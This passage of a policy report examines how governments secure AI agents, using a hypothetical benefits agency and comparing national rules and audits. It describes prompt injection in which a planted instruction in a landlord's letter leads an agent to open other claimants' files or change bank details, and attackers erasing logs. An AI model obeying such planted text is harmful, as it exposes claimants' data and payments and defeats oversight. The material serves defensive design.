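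The records system should check permissions at every request. In another scenario from the joint guidance, an attacker compromises one of an agent's components. The agent keeps relying on a permission check from start-up, which gives the attacker access to account-management functions.

On 15 September 2026 NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. According to Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. These measures work well against theft but do much less against prompt injection, because an agent that follows a planted instruction is using its own valid token. The agency then relies on the token's narrow scope to limit what the agent can reach.

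### Human approval for consequential actions

The six bodies want a person to approve any action that would have a serious effect or be hard to reverse, such as deleting important records. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, a planted instruction could make it treat a change of bank details as routine.

Asking for approval too often defeats the purpose of asking. NIST compares it to a known login attack, in which criminals send repeated approval requests until the victim taps "allow" to make them stop. Even without an attacker, an agent that constantly asks for permission can train its users to approve requests for the same reason.

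Suppose the benefits agency's agent asked for approval five times for each of 5,000 weekly letters. At 30 seconds each, the 25,000 requests would take about 208 hours a week, the work of more than five full-time staff, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If the agent asked only about changes to bank details, and these came up in 2% of cases, it would make 100 requests a week. Caseworkers could spend five minutes on each, perhaps phoning the claimant, and finish in a little over eight hours.

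The content of the approval screen matters as much as how often caseworkers are asked to approve something. If the agent writes the summary, a misdirected agent may describe a fraudulent change as a spelling correction, so the screen should show the old and new account numbers directly from the records system. It should never ask for a password, because NIST warns that an agent's requests for more information can become a way to collect users' credentials.

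Some actions don't need advance approval if staff can easily undo them. In its July advice on agents in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked for actions that people can review and reverse, and for a way to halt an agent mid-task. The benefits agency could let its agent update phone numbers without approval and keep the old ones for a month. It could also hold each letter for an hour before posting it, so staff have time to stop a bad batch.

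### Logs that lead back to a person

An agent's log has to cover more than the questions and answers recorded for an assistant. For each task, the benefits agency would need to know which caseworker started it, which agent carried it out, what the agent read, which tools it used, and who approved the result. In the landlord's letter case, the log would show that the caseworker made an ordinary request, and that the agent opened the letter, then tried to open someone else's file and was refused. From that sequence, an investigator could reasonably suspect the letter and clear the caseworker.

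The log can prove that the caseworker started the task, but not that they wanted everything the agent then did. The agency should therefore record requests and approvals separately, and decide in advance who is responsible for an action that nobody requested. The joint guidance recommends assigning that responsibility explicitly.

An attacker who controls an agent will want to erase the evidence. The six bodies therefore advise preventing agents from writing to the logs and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. They admit that complete logs can be enormous and repetitive. For a small security team, an automatic alert for a few clear warning signs, such as an agent trying to open a claim outside its task, would probably be more useful than trying to read every log.

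Tracing actions becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. FDD points out that the US government's main catalogue of security controls assumes an organisation can attribute each action to a specific actor, but this is difficult if agents create other agents. The benefits agency could avoid most of this problem by blocking its agent from creating others, since it doesn't need them to draft a letter.

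### What standards bodies have and have not settled

NIST and the six bodies agree that an agent should have its own identity. NIST says agencies can already issue short-lived tokens that serve a narrow purpose and work with only one service. It names two standards as suitable starting points: OAuth 2.0 for permissions, and SPIFFE for giving running programs cryptographic identities. A lack of standards is therefore not a good reason for an agency to give its agent a caseworker's password.

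Many questions specific to agents remain open. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February 2026, NIST's Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They also asked how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation, and how to judge whether a user may see an answer an agent has assembled from several sources. Engineers are still working on standards for passing permissions down a chain of agents so that no agent receives more access than the one before it. Responding to a separate CAISI request for information on securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common login standard, warned that people expect finer control over agents than current access systems can deliver.

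NIST's paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST staff followed up on 27 October with a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as collecting comments, with a draft project description to come. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but agencies that are deploying agents now will have to make many of these decisions without it.

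Work on identifying agents across organisations is further behind. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Agents acting for members of the public are harder still to identify. A claimant might have a personal AI agent fill in the benefits agency's forms using the claimant's own password, and the agency might be unable to tell the agent from the claimant. NIST's project leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

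### What tight permissions cost

Tight permissions make an agent less useful. Sometimes a claimant's entitlement depends on a partner's income, and an agent limited to one claim can't look that up, so it has to stop and ask the caseworker.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One plans the work from the user's request alone and never sees outside documents. The other reads the documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and, before each action, checks where the data came from and whether it may go where the action would send it. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with a provable guarantee against the attacks it covers, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

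If the same gap of seven percentage points applied to the benefits agency's 5,000 weekly letters, caseworkers would have to finish another 350 themselves. At ten minutes each, that is about 58 hours a week. The real figure could be quite different, because AgentDojo's simulated tasks aren't benefits claims. The agency could measure its own gap in a trial.

An agency can estimate the time lost to restrictions much better than the harm they prevent, since nobody knows how many people will try to plant instructions in benefits claims. But the possible harms are very unequal. A blocked lookup delays a caseworker by ten minutes, while a leaked address could lead a violent former partner to a claimant's door, and no later correction would undo that. This justifies strict limits on reading other people's files, sending anything outside the agency and changing where money goes, even if they slow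 work considerably. The case for restricting drafting is weaker, because a caseworker can delete a bad draft.

The six bodies recommend giving an agent little access at first and expanding it in stages, and they put containing risk ahead of efficiency. The benefits agency can use the log of refused requests to decide where to expand access first. If the agent keeps requesting a partner's income for good reasons, the agency could let it retrieve that one figure without opening the partner's file.

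## How do national cybersecurity strategies reach one agency's AI?

Ministers publish strategies that contain broad aims, such as protecting essential services. Officials then have to turn an aim into a law or directive that binds agencies, a standard that lists security measures (usually called controls), an agency policy and, finally, a setting in the assistant's configuration, such as the ten-minute token or the limit of 40 claims. They can strengthen or drop a duty at any of these steps.

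### Australia: from the strategy to a search filter

Australia's 2023–2030 Cyber Security Strategy aims to make the country a world leader in cyber security by 2030. The government is carrying it out in three phases called horizons, and the second runs from 2026 to 2028. The minister for cyber security, Tony Burke, announced the second phase's 19 actions and 64 initiatives on 11 June 2026, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2*.

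The Department of Home Affairs' *Horizon 2 Action Plan* (2026) names a lead agency for each initiative. Under Action 4.2, which covers the government's own systems, Home Affairs has to adapt existing security requirements to newer risks and tighten the rules for buying technology. It also has to reduce the risk from outdated technology in "Systems of Government Significance" and prepare incident playbooks for them. These systems are the government's most critical services and could well include a national benefits payment system.

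The plan gives tasks to the departments it names but places no duty on the benefits agency. If the agency is an Australian federal body, its duties come from the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) and, through it, the Information Security Manual. Here is how the plan's aim could become a setting on the letter-writing assistant.

| Step | Document | Content | What officials still have to decide |
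|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Horizon 2 Action Plan | Improve the Australian Government's cyber security | Which measures to require |
| Binding policy | PSPF | Implement the Information Security Manual | Which of its controls apply to this system |
| Standard | Information Security Manual | Give users and services only the access their duties require | What a caseworker's duties require |
| Agency policy | The agency's access rules | Caseworkers may read the claims in their queue that day | How the software will know what is in the queue |
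| Setting | Configuration of the retrieval program | Look up the queue before every search and leave out all other claims | Who tests the filter, and how often |

The manual's wording on access closely matches that of practice 4.3, so an agency that implements the manual properly has done much of what the practice requires. But the manual doesn't define a caseworker's duties. The agency chooses the relevant controls, has someone assess them, and asks a senior official to authorise the system and accept the remaining risk. Two agencies could therefore both follow the manual and still run the same assistant with quite different filters.

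Home Affairs can also skip most of these steps. In February 2025, the head of the department issued a direction on DeepSeek that applied to every federal device and left agencies nothing to interpret. That works for a named product, but it would be much harder to write a direction that set the right level of access for every job in the government.

Agencies do much of the checking themselves and report to Home Affairs each year on how far they meet the framework. The framework doesn't generally bind the states, which have their own policies. A state benefits office that shared a system with a federal department would have to work out how to satisfy both the framework and its state's policies. Under action 4.3, Home Affairs will design a National Cyber Security Compact to help all levels of government work together, but that commitment doesn't yet settle whose rules apply.

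### What Australia's plan requires for AI

The plan places firmer requirements on agencies for quantum computing than for AI. Large quantum computers may one day break much of today's encryption, so Home Affairs will use the PSPF to require federal agencies to plan their move to encryption that should withstand them. The AI initiatives under the same action do not require any agency to change how it secures its own AI. Home Affairs will study AI threats with trusted partners, assess whether existing crisis plans could handle a major AI incident, and seek better information about AI incidents in critical infrastructure.

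The plan's summary also promises to stay ahead of AI threats through the Australian AI Safety Institute and refers to two actions. The only task assigned to the institute by name in those actions is to deliver the government's expectations for data centres and AI infrastructure developers.

The Department of Home Affairs supports its claim that AI is a growing risk with an IBM finding that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. The figure leaves out organisations that had no incident. If 97% of those also lacked the controls, comparing the two groups would give no evidence that the controls help.

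The lack of AI-specific duties may not matter much if the general security duties are good. The plan's proposed minimum security standards for technology purchases would cover an AI supplier without mentioning AI. Home Affairs also wants to use government purchasing to promote CyberSmart, a new security certification for small and medium businesses. A small firm that maintains the benefits agency's retrieval program might therefore need CyberSmart certification before it could bid.

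Agencies also must keep up with changing standards. Australian agencies have long worked to the Essential Eight, a list of basic measures that includes prompt patching and tight control of administrator accounts. Orro (2026), a technology vendor, reports that the Australian Signals Directorate opened a consultation in June 2026 on retiring the list over about two years and replacing it with a broader series. If the benefits agency's contract names the Essential Eight as a requirement for the contractor, the agency should add "or its successor" before the list is retired.

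### The US strategy and the June order

The White House published *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) on 6 March. Under the fifth of its six broad "pillars", the administration promises to "secure the AI technology stack", including data centres. The document doesn't define the stack or explain how to secure it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the National Cyber Director had promised an accompanying action plan, but that it did not appear to have been released with the strategy. EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* adds that the strategy introduced no immediate compliance requirements.

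President Trump gave agencies more specific work on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* says the order puts many of the strategy's themes into practice through existing security bodies. Three days later, Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security whose supplier rules came out of the dispute with Anthropic. Together, the order and memorandum set these deadlines, among others.

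| Duty | Deadline in 2026 | Public result |
|---|---|---|
| CISA to release binding directives and guidance to protect civilian federal systems | 2 July | Directive on security updates, 10 June |
| Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July | Launch announced on 14 July |
| Several agencies to create a testing process and a voluntary access framework for advanced models | 1 August | Voluntary testing programme in existence by 27 August |
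| Intelligence and defence chiefs to develop baseline AI security practices | 3 October | No public version found by early December |
| The same chiefs to submit standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | No public version found by early December |

Only CISA clearly acted on time, by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026), which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. The directive does not by itself meet the order's other requests to CISA, which were to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and help agencies, local governments and utilities get access to them. CISA had probably been working on the directive before the order, which came only eight days earlier.

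The directive covers patching in general, but AI is one of the reasons for it. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA cited both AI's effect on how many flaws people find and the shorter time agencies have to fix them before attackers exploit them.

The directive also reached suppliers within days. FedRAMP (2026) announced on 16 June that matching rules on finding and reporting flaws would become mandatory by 7 December. Suppose the benefits agency is American and its contractor runs the assistant in a FedRAMP-authorised cloud. A flaw in a code library would take priority if the affected server faced the internet, criminals were already exploiting the flaw, an attack could run automatically, and a successful attack would do serious damage. The same flaw on an isolated test machine could wait. Of the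 measures that followed the March strategy, this one is the easiest to trace from the White House to a contractor's engineer, and it required no AI-specific rule.

The clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, is a public-private body that coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates the White House announcement to 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The order only required the agencies to form the clearinghouse, so they may have met the deadline before the announcement. According to CyberScoop, the White House said at the launch that it was already receiving intelligence about flaws.

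### Early access to advanced models

Section 3 of the order concerns "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold the NSA director chooses. Developers may voluntarily let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined. The programme therefore existed within four weeks of the deadline, but the public cannot judge how much of the industry it covers.

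Even full participation would help the benefits agency only indirectly. The order calls for the NSA to measure a model's ability to hack computers, using a classified benchmarking process. The agency needs to know whether the model will leak a claimant's file or follow an instruction in a landlord's letter, and even a model with little hacking ability could do both.

CISA's role in the next round of policy is unclear. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that public discussions of the White House's new AI task force had left CISA out. The experts he cites worry mainly about the task force's work with operators of critical infrastructure. The omission also matters for civilian agencies, because CISA is the body that issues binding cybersecurity directives to them. Without CISA, the task force would need another way to make its advice binding.

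### NSPM-11's baseline for national security AI

The White House defined the AI technology stack in NSPM-11, after the March strategy had left it undefined. The stack includes chips, servers and cloud services, data pipelines and labelling, models, the security measures around them, and applications. This is broadly the AI supply chain described in the first section.

Section 5(e) requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the director of the NSA to develop a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with guidance that sets baseline security practices. Section 5(f) calls for standard methods of testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. These should include ways to confirm that a high-security system meets its requirements and to keep it compliant. If the agencies do this well, an intelligence office could reuse another office's test results instead of repeating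 the tests.

White House officials must review both documents before any publication, and the testing methods may be classified, so the October deadline may have been met even though there is no public version. Without one, suppliers, researchers and civilian agencies can't yet use the work. Barbee-Garrett and colleagues expect the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements, but suppliers can't prepare for those requirements until they see them.

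NSPM-11 rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on national security AI and its associated guidance on 5 June, but the new baseline wasn't due for another 120 days. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the change as a loss of safeguards. It would have been more secure to leave the old minimum practices in force until the new ones were ready.

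Agencies still had to follow general cybersecurity rules. A week after NSPM-11, the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which covers national security systems of every kind. These systems must meet or exceed NIST's cybersecurity standards unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. The committee's directives are binding, and the director of the NSA can issue emergency ones. Each agency must keep an inventory of its national security systems and update it every year.

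NSPM-12 also puts the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, in charge of overseeing national security systems in civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. The NSA may lend staff to OMB and assess the systems directly. So an AI system that handles classified information in the energy department, for example, has an outside overseer even if the AI baseline never becomes public. The benefits agency's assistant would normally fall outside both memoranda.

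### NIST's control sets for AI

A civilian US agency gets most of its security controls from NIST's main catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. Federal law requires agencies to protect their systems according to NIST's standards, and OMB, CISA and each agency's inspector general help check that they do. The catalogue already includes least privilege, but it was not written with model weights or retrieval in mind.

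NIST is filling that gap with overlays. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. An overlay for a model fine-tuned on benefits letters, for example, might apply least privilege to the old letters and the weights as well as the live case files.

NIST published a concept paper for the AI overlays on 14 August 2025. According to its project page, it planned to release a public draft of the first overlay early in the 2026 financial year, which began that October, and then continue one use case at a time. In January 2026, it issued an annotated outline (NIST, 2026) and asked for comments by 13 February, before writing the full draft. The outline covers an overview and a first overlay on predictive AI, which sorts or scores cases. That overlay would suit a program that flags suspicious claims. The letter-writing assistant is generative, so its agency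 would have to adapt the advice or wait for another overlay.

NIST is also drafting a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains that the profile is meant for a broad range of organisations, including those that want to use AI for defence or guard against attackers who use it. The overlays are supposed to complement the profile with specific controls.

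None of this is compulsory in itself. NIST invites organisations to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as apply to them. An overlay would bind the benefits agency only if OMB, the agency's own leadership or a contract required it. For civilian agencies, the promise to secure the AI technology stack therefore leads to optional advice that was still at the outline stage early in 2026.

### The UK's voluntary code and Ireland's guidelines

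Britain began with a voluntary code written specifically for AI. In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers and operators should, among other things, secure their supply chain, document their data, models and prompts, test the system, monitor its behaviour, and dispose of data and models properly.

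The government then took it to ETSI, a European standards body, which turned the principles into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard is also voluntary, but it is more useful to a buyer because a department can cite it by number in a contract and ask the supplier to show how it meets each provision. A supplier in another country can work to the same text. British officials have in effect written an AI security rule that other governments can adopt without copying British law.

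Departments' binding duties come mainly from the government's general security standard and its classification rules. Under a programme called GovAssure, departments assess their critical systems against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, and independent reviewers check the results. The review can cover AI systems, but a department doesn't fail merely for ignoring the AI code. A department can make its own AI rules compulsory without waiting for Parliament, as DWP has done with an AI security policy that binds its staff and suppliers.

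Ireland's 2026 guidelines for public bodies, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, are advisory too. They use examples, such as a department that reviews its AI assistant's logs every month. These are easier to apply than a list of principles because a small agency can start from the example closest to its own plans. But the monthly review becomes a duty only when a department puts it in its own policy and assigns someone to do it. Ireland's binding obligations come mostly from data protection law and from the EU.

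### The EU's binding rules

EU law reaches an agency's AI partly through the NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law that covers central government bodies, with exceptions for areas such as defence and policing. Each member state decides whether to include local government. The bodies it covers must control access, report significant incidents and manage their risks, including those from suppliers. A national authority supervises them, though governments may exempt public bodies from fines. Because NIS2 is a directive, each state has to write it into national law, and Ireland was among the many that missed the October 2024 deadline.

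The AI Act applies directly and contains security duties written for AI. Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to protect it against attacks such as data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like this one.

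Whether the high-risk rules cover the benefits agency's assistant depends on what it does. A tool that only drafts letters after a caseworker has made the decision would probably fall outside them. The same model on the same servers could become high-risk if the agency let it recommend stopping a payment. Classifying tools this way is a sensible way to concentrate effort on decisions that can hurt people, but it is a poor guide to confidentiality risk, because the drafting tool reads the same medical evidence.

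For benefits systems, the provider normally assesses its own compliance before selling the product, and national authorities can investigate later. An agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's duties. Meeting ETSI's standard doesn't by itself establish compliance with the Act, because European standards bodies are writing separate standards to support it.

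NIS2 does not cover the European Commission or the EU's other institutions. They have their own cybersecurity regulation, adopted in 2023, with an interinstitutional board to monitor them and CERT-EU to help. The theft of the Commission's cloud key therefore fell under that regulation, while Irish authorities would have been responsible for dealing with the same theft from an Irish ministry.

### China's rules for government AI

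China combines general security law with specific instructions to officials. Under the Cybersecurity Law, organisations must grade their systems by the harm a compromise would do and protect them accordingly. The police oversee this scheme, and the more important systems need regular testing. A separate law on state secrets controls what information officials may put on each network.

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued guidelines on government use of large AI models. The guidelines treat the models as assistants to officials, warn against entering state secrets into systems not approved for them, and say that counties and smaller units should generally reuse computing power and models from higher levels of government. The guidelines aren't a statute, but a county office can't easily ignore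 instructions from two central bodies.

Sharing models this way means a county benefits office with one overworked administrator doesn't have to secure its own server. But a backdoor or a faulty permission in a provincial model could affect every county that uses it.

China's better-known measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services for the public. They would cover a chatbot that answers claimants' questions but generally not an assistant that only caseworkers use.

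| Government | Main binding security rules | Rules specific to AI | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (federal) | PSPF and the Information Security Manual | DeepSeek direction; advice on generative AI | Agencies report on themselves to Home Affairs |
| US (civilian) | Federal information security law, CISA directives | NIST overlays, optional and in development | OMB, CISA and inspectors general |
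| US (national security) | NSPM-12 and the committee's directives | NSPM-11 baseline, not public | The committee, the NSA and OMB |
| UK | Government security standard | 13-principle code and ETSI standard, both voluntary | Independent reviewers under GovAssure |
| Ireland | EU and national law | 2026 guidelines, advisory; EU AI Act | National authorities |
| EU law | NIS2, once in national law | AI Act, binding for high-risk uses once in force | National authorities; providers assess themselves first |
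| China | Cybersecurity and state secrets laws | 2025 guidelines for government models | Cyberspace, police and secrecy authorities |

### Fast adoption against vetting

American policy aims for national security agencies to adopt AI both quickly and securely. NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models to be available to national security staff "without delay", and section 4(a) gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they could bring in new models rapidly. The baseline security practices and testing methods were due within the same 120 days, but only as first drafts for review. If agencies met these deadlines, they would have been ready to buy faster before the security rules were final.

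Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. That is fair, although the memorandum also requires "rigorous" testing. Having tests ready before adoption matters more than calling them rigorous, because an agency under pressure to adopt a model in October will use whatever tests it has by then.

Slow vetting can also be a security risk, and it adds to the delay before new models reach government clouds. If a new version cuts successful prompt injections from 10% to 1%, every month spent on paperwork keeps the agency on the weaker version. The benefits agency could approve the new version for drafting after a short set of tests and keep it away from bank details until longer tests were done. A single approval date for every use would either expose payments to a model that hadn't been tested enough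 or delay its use for letters unnecessarily.

### Domestic suppliers against choice

In the March strategy, the White House promised to move away from "adversary vendors" in critical infrastructure and use American technology. It also promised to lower barriers so that the government could buy the best technology available. American agencies can mostly do both because the strongest models are American, but that is harder when the best open-weight model for an isolated machine is Chinese.

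NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for dependence on single vendors and asks agencies to buy from diverse suppliers, but its provisions on uncooperative companies could reduce the number of suppliers. If three developers can meet a requirement and the government excludes one, the other two gain bargaining power, and a fault at either does more damage.

Most other governments can't choose a domestic frontier model. An Australian benefits agency that uses an American model depends on a company subject to American orders, even if Australians own the data centre. Horizon 2 includes support for local cyber security firms, which may give the agency an Australian scanner or integrator but won't give it an Australian rival to Claude or GPT. It seems more realistic for such a government to keep the data and access controls under local authority and make the model easy to replace.

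Since January 2026, China's public buyers have deducted 20% from the price of domestic products when comparing them with foreign ones. A domestic server offered at 120,000 yuan is treated as costing 96,000, so it beats a foreign one at 100,000, but the buyer still pays 120,000. That may be a reasonable price for supply that no foreign government can cut off, but it doesn't make the server's firmware any safer.

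### National rules against shared systems

A cloud company may run the same assistant for agencies in several countries, and each country will want evidence in its own form. Australia uses registered assessors and the United States uses FedRAMP, although they examine many of the same things. Reporting duties also differ. NIS2 gives the companies it covers 24 hours to provide an early warning of a significant incident, while GSA's contract clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation. If a breach fell under both rules, a contractor's small security team would have to complete two sets of forms while still looking for the intruder.

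Home Affairs accepts that this is a problem within Australia and plans a single webform for businesses to report cyber incidents. Across borders, a shared standard is a more promising remedy. If the benefits agency accepted an assessment against ETSI's standard from a reviewer it trusted, the supplier could prepare the evidence once. The agency would then test only the parts specific to its own system, such as the filter that hides fraud files from caseworkers.

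Complete harmonisation would go too far, because countries classify information differently and distrust different foreign states. A flaw in a single worldwide rule would also affect everyone who followed it. Governments can share tests of encryption and patching fairly easily, but they are much less likely to agree on whose engineers may see an intelligence agency's prompts.

### One general regime or separate rules for AI?

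Many security officials would rather have a single cybersecurity regime than separate rules for AI. Agencies already know the general rules, must follow them, and are checked for compliance. Some of the worst incidents so far, including the European Commission breach and the second LiteLLM attack, resulted from stolen or leaked keys, and a separate AI rulebook would have added little in either case. An agency that had to satisfy two rulebooks might spend its time reconciling them instead of cancelling old keys. General rules also cover AI hidden inside other products, which an agency might not think to put through a special AI process.

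But an agency could follow every item on a general checklist and still deploy a poisoned model. The usual controls wouldn't require anyone to check who could edit the training letters, or to repeat the tests when the developer replaced the model. An assessor who looked only for unauthorised access would also find nothing wrong in the case of the landlord's letter.

Principles such as least privilege and integrity already cover these cases in theory, as supporters of a general regime can point out. But applying them requires somebody to notice that "data" includes the model's memory of old letters, and a small agency may have nobody who would. Rules that leave more to interpretation therefore favour agencies that already have experts.

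NIST is attempting what is probably the best arrangement, which is to add AI controls to the general catalogue and have the same people check both. But an agency may choose to adopt none of the additions. Governments could make a short list compulsory: approve and record each model version, test it again after a change, filter out restricted documents before they reach the model, and require a person to approve actions that are hard to undo. An agency using a public chatbot to tidy up press releases could skip most of that list, while one whose AI can change where a benefit payment goes should have to meet all of it.

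## Do agencies follow the rules, and do the rules work?

Rules improve security only if they work and agencies follow them, so an agency's compliance record alone is weak evidence of how secure it is. Auditors have started to check whether agencies follow rules for AI, and have mostly found poor compliance. There is less evidence on whether compliance reduces harm, and most of it comes from ordinary cybersecurity rather than AI.

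### AI systems without security approval

Since 2014, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has required a senior official to authorise every IT system before it goes live. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, found that 73 of the 82 AI uses in operation had started without an authorisation. Two of the other nine lacked required paperwork.

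The inspectors blamed a process that put adopting AI ahead of securing it. They also picked eight uses that seemed likely to affect people's rights, safety or access to services, and found that officials had not carried out or documented the required reviews. The department had met four of seven government-wide AI requirements by appointing a chief AI officer, writing a compliance plan, and publishing a strategy and an inventory. It had not met the three that required changes to how people work, which were updating its policies, writing a policy for generative AI and managing the risks of high-impact systems.

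A missing authorisation shows that nobody senior had formally accepted a system's risks, but it doesn't prove that the system is insecure. The true number of unapproved uses may be higher than 73, because USDA compiles its inventory by asking the owners of AI systems to report them once a year, and the 82 would not include a system that nobody reported.

Other auditors have used different tests, so their results can't be combined into a single pass rate. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined AI at the tax office and the health department. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* describes an audit of state agencies in New South Wales. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), by Britain's National Audit Office, drew on the independent GovAssure reviews, which covered important IT systems rather than AI specifically.

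| Audit | Examined | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA OIG, May 2026 | 82 AI uses | Authorised before operation | 9 passed (11%) |
| ANAO, February 2025 | 43 AI models at the tax office | Completed data ethics assessment | 26% passed |
| ANAO, September 2026 | An AI fraud-detection model at the health department | Proper assessment of cyber security and other risks before use | Failed |
| New South Wales, August 2026 | 10 state agencies | Keeps a register of its AI | All 10 did, but the registers were incomplete |
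| UK National Audit Office, January 2025 | 58 critical IT systems | Basic security controls | Significant gaps, no overall pass rate |

The tax office result is about ethics, and a model that passes that test could still leak taxpayers' records. The health department's fraud model predated the government's AI rules, which partly excuses the missing assessment. ANAO rated the department's general arrangements for managing AI "largely effective", but the department's own stocktake in June 2026 found some unrestricted and unapproved AI use. Good committees and policies evidently don't guarantee that staff use only approved tools.

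In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged agencies to collect lessons from each AI purchase and apply them to the next. GAO reviewed 13 purchases at four agencies, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. That is enough to find recurring problems but far too few to estimate how often agencies comply.

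### Australia's yearly figures

Every year the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) asks federal bodies how far they have implemented the Essential Eight, the list of basic security measures. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) covers the year to June 2025, when 180 bodies (94%) responded. Only 22% had reached Maturity Level 2, on a scale from 0 to 3, on all eight measures, up from 15% a year earlier.

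This is a demanding test, because a body's overall level is that of its weakest measure. A body that reached Level 2 on seven measures and Level 1 on the eighth would count as Level 1. Level 2 is compulsory for about half of federal bodies, and ASD only recommends it to the rest. The published 22% combines the two groups, so it is not the rate of compliance among bodies bound by the requirement.

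Two of the eight measures concern access. For restricting administrator privileges, 46% of bodies reached Level 2, up from 31%. For multi-factor authentication, 34% did, up from 23% but below the 54% of two years before. The share fell from 54% because ASD tightened the rule in November 2023, not because agencies removed protection. ASD stopped accepting weaker proofs of identity, such as security questions, which some agencies had relied on to comply in early 2023.

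The yearly figures may soon become harder to compare again because ASD launched a successor to the list, the ASD Essentials, in October 2026. ASD will maintain both during a transition.

The share of bodies that had assessed the risks from their suppliers of applications, equipment and services fell from 74% to 70%. The figure doesn't separate out AI, so it may include bodies that vetted their laptop supplier but never checked who trained their chatbot.

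Agencies score much better on another assessment. GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) reports that 79% of federal bodies rated themselves effective on technology security under the Protective Security Policy Framework in the same year. ASD expects the results to differ somewhat because the two assessments use different models. A minister who saw only the 79% figure would be unlikely to realise that most bodies fell short on at least one basic measure.

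Both results depend heavily on agencies' own reports, which are not always independently checked. In New South Wales, 59% of reporting agencies had no independent assurance of their reported cyber compliance, according to techpartner.news' *Third-party management of cyber ‘a significant challenge’, NSW Audit Office claims*.

Where auditors do check, problems last for years. ANAO's *Interim report key financial controls of major entities 2025–26* covers 27 of the largest federal bodies and lists 86 findings, 73 of them carried over from earlier years. Of the 86, 61 concerned IT controls, and nearly two-thirds of those were about security. ANAO raised the rating of one finding, about how the Attorney-General's Department checks network access after people leave, from minor to moderate. These audits cover financial systems, but an AI assistant that searches an agency's files depends on the same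 accounts and permissions.

### The defence acquisition study

An agency can follow a rule only if its staff can work out from it what to do. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested this for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for acquiring software. An office that uses the pathway writes a set of plans for matters such as testing, cybersecurity and long-term support before it starts development.

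Lugo and Davis took two hypothetical programmes through the planning phase. One was an AI system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight routes. Both had to follow the same policies, so if the guidance was adequate for the flight planner but not for the targeting system, the cause was probably something particular to AI.

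They rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting system, the guidance was explicit only on testing. It was partial on data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, long-term management, and human oversight. The guidance for the flight planner was generally sufficient.

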